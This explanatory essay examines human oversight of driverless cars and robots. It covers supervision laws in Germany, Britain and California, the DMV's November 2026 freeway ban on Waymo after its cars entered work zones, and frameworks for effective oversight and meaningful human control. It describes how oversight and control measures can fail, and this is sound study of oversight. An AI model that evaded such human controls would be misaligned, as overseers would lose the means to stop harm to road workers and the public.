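German law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch continuously. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to enter a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. A driverless taxi stuck behind a removal van therefore needs the supervisor's approval before it crosses a solid line, even if it can judge the gap itself. Since December 2025, a separate regulation has allowed people to drive vehicles remotely in approved areas.

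British law takes nearly the opposite approach to monitoring. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately in the driving. A car that needs constant monitoring to be safe therefore doesn't qualify. When nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey, which allows remote assistance.

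The Defense Department's directive is an internal policy, not a law passed by Congress. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the setting. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also calls for training and for controls that trained operators can readily understand.

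### California's new powers

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify its cars' operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. If the next town is outside that domain, engineers have to prevent a car from driving itself there, even if it could do so well.

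California's DMV adopted a large revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), remote assistants now need training and a valid driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop. A foreign licence counts, so they can work abroad.

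Since July, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Emergency officials can now also close an area to driverless cars by electronic message. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message.

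The state has replaced disengagement reports with reports on other events, including "immobilisations". A stop in a traffic lane counts as an immobilisation only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. During the power cut, fewer than 4 percent of Waymo's 1,593 long stops ended with somebody retrieving the car, so at most 63 would count. Counting immobilisations is a reasonable way to measure how often cars get completely stuck, but it doesn't measure how often they need advice.

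Police can now send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), this power dates from 1 July 2026, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond. The Assembly's paper points out that the rules attach no penalty to a notice.

The DMV's most useful new power may be to restrict a company without shutting it down. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, Cruise's driverless taxis blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, and the DMV settled for a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. The DMV can now limit the number of cars, their hours, the weather they drive in or the types of road they use, or require a person on board.

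### The freeway order of November 2026

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company paused its freeway rides that month. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year.

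On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them on Interstate 280, a maneuver called a traffic break. Potter describes an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Video of the incident spread widely.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, which ended freeway rides in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The order covered Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. Also on 11 November, Waymo suspended its remaining freeway rides, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The order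 became public on 17 November.

The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. He told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the latest incidents happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after those in May. The order will stay in place until Waymo shows it has fixed the problems, and the DMV has given no date for lifting it.

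Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying the wider pause was to "evaluate our performance". According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its rides on city streets continued.

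In earlier disputes, Waymo has cited its safety record, claiming 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all kinds of driverless trips, so the cars could still have a serious weakness at roadworks. The description "largely isolated" is hard to reconcile with the company's own recall report. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety after so few incidents, since a car that enters a work zone may miss the workers by luck. But a count of incursions doesn't show how often the cars handled roadworks correctly, and neither side's reported statements include that figure.

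The order reduced the practical autonomy of Waymo's cars on California's freeways to zero, although the cars were as capable on 12 November as they had been on 10 November. It applied even to stretches without roadworks, where the cars may have driven very well. A narrower rule might have kept them out of work zones only, but a car or the staff guiding it would have had to know where every work zone was, which was the original problem.

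The usual percentages might not show such a loss. Suppose a company's cars make 1,000 trips a day, 300 of them by freeway, and finish 990 without help. After a freeway ban, 200 of the freeway trips move to slower streets, and passengers make the other 100 some other way. If the cars still finish 99 percent of their trips without help, the company can report the same rate, although the number of those trips has dropped from 990 to 891.

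### What an overseer needs

Laws can require a company to appoint an overseer, but having one doesn't by itself make a robot safer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Dagstuhl seminar, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three ways oversight can do this, each harder than the last: a person can take over when the machine fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone.

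To monitor a system, a human overseer needs to get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill, willingness and an available action that would work in the situation. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus's signals were off. She had the authority to answer, and the car was waiting for her, but she either lacked the right information or misread it.

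The Dagstuhl report includes a shorter list by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz, which says that an effective overseer has enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and suitable intentions for the role. The last condition is easy to forget. A remote assistant whose bonus depends on quick answers may not look at a scene again, even if she knows she should and has the authority to do so.

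| What she needs | Example of a legal duty | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers must let overseers understand a system's limits (EU) | Whether she will recognise a particular failure |
| Authority | Employers must give overseers the necessary authority (EU) | Whether her manager will object when she uses it |
| Time | Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds (California) | Whether 30 seconds is soon enough |
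| A workable means | The supervisor must be able to switch off automated driving (Germany) | Whether stopping there is safe |
| Willingness | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias (EU) | Whether awareness changes what she does |

The duty concerning automation bias looks particularly hard to fulfil. In the flight experiments by Parasuraman and his colleagues, people knew that their software was imperfect but still missed many of its failures. A company could train every overseer about automation bias and document the training without reducing accidents.

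People are much more likely to meet the German demand. The vehicle stops itself and presents the supervisor with a question, so she doesn't have to spot a rare mistake at speed during hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly. The vehicle still has to detect when it needs her, and she can answer wrongly, as the Austin case shows.

Authority to intervene can also be hard to use in practice. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on the burden of carrying it out. Suppose a hospital lets any nurse stop a delivery robot, but restarting it takes a technician 40 minutes. Nurses will probably learn to tolerate the robot blocking a doorway for a minute or two, and may hesitate to stop it when it does something dangerous. Giving them a restart button would improve oversight more than expanding their job descriptions.

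One person can't supply everything oversight requires, so Gaube and colleagues divide it into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual actions. In the systemic layer, engineers and others look for patterns and change the system. In the compliance layer, officials or compliance staff enforce the rules. On Route 101, neither the software nor anybody in the real-time layer kept the three cars out of the closure. Waymo's June recall was systemic oversight, but it had not been enough. The DMV then acted in the compliance layer, after the incidents but before anyone was hurt. On this view, the freeway order was also human oversight, and arguably the most effective in the episode.

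The framework includes a template where a company can record who watches what, who may intervene and how. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a written oversight plan. They did not measure whether it reduces harm, and none involved a vehicle or a mobile robot.

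### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people thought that a human pressing a button without understanding the situation was not really in control. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
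- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying a passenger who is late for a flight reaches a freeway lane that a road crew has closed. The crew's safety is a reason to stay out, and it outweighs the passenger's hurry. Tracking requires the taxi to stay out while that reason applies and to go through if a worker waves it on. Engineers can build in this response beforehand, so nobody has to be watching at the time. Tracing requires someone, perhaps the manager who approved freeway service, to know how well the taxi detects closures and to accept responsibility for sending it onto the freeway.

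| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi avoids closures, and the manager knows its limits | Met | Met |
| The taxi avoids closures, but nobody at the company understands when it might fail | Met, as far as anyone can tell | Not met |
| The taxi drives into closures, and the manager knew that it might | Not met | Met |
| A remote driver steers the taxi into the closure because her video is late | Not met | Depends on who knew about the delay |

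The first taxi is highly autonomous and under meaningful human control, so high autonomy and high control can coexist. The last taxi has hardly any autonomy, and the person steering it still can't make it respond to the workers. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made a related argument in 2020, drawing automation and human control as two separate axes instead of opposite ends of one scale. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings.

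This is correct but incomplete, because "control" has more than one meaning. Control in the sense of approving each action reduces practical autonomy, as with the German taxi and the solid line, but control in the sense of tracking does not. A company that advertises both full autonomy and full human control should be able to explain which kind it means.

Tracking is also hard to test. One correct stop doesn't show that a taxi responds to the workers' safety, since it might stop at any orange cone. Engineers would have to test it with stray cones and no closure, a closure with few cones, and a worker waving traffic through. They would also have to decide whose reasons count when people disagree. The conditions don't settle this, although the answer is fairly obvious in the roadworks case.

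### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human in an automated system may serve mainly to absorb blame, as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator takes the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, the public story centred on human error, although the machines had made the situation hard to understand.

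The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her argument. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. But the crash investigators had blamed the company as well as the driver.

Elish's argument doesn't require operators to be innocent. Even if the driver was at fault because she had been looking at her phone, that is no reason to think Uber less responsible, since responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. The practical danger is that a company that can blame a careless employee has less reason to change a job that makes carelessness likely.

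Lawmakers can also place responsibility on someone other than the human overseer. California's police send their notices to the manufacturer, not to a remote assistant. The British Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while an authorised vehicle drives itself, but this protection depends on the same scheme planned for 2027. Such rules work only if they have consequences for the company. A Californian notice carries no set penalty, whereas the freeway order immediately stopped part of Waymo's business.

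Langer and Sterz offer a third answer, arguing that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. So somebody who lacks the knowledge or power to prevent harm is not an effective overseer, and it would be unfair to blame her for the harm. Before appointing an overseer, a company can ask whether it would be fair to blame her for a failure. If it would be unfair, she probably can't prevent the failure either. This check needs some care, because a person can also be to blame for her own ignorance, as when she looks at a phone instead of the road.

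None of these replies justifies a rule that requires a human overseer but no evidence that she can do the job. In 2022, the public policy researcher Ben Green proposed that government agencies using algorithms should have to show evidence that people can perform the oversight the agencies rely on. The same requirement would suit robots. For example, before a regulator accepted remote assistants as a safeguard around school buses, the self-driving car company would have to test them on recorded scenes and report how often they were wrong. If they were wrong too often, the company would have to improve the test results, find another safeguard or keep its cars away from school buses.
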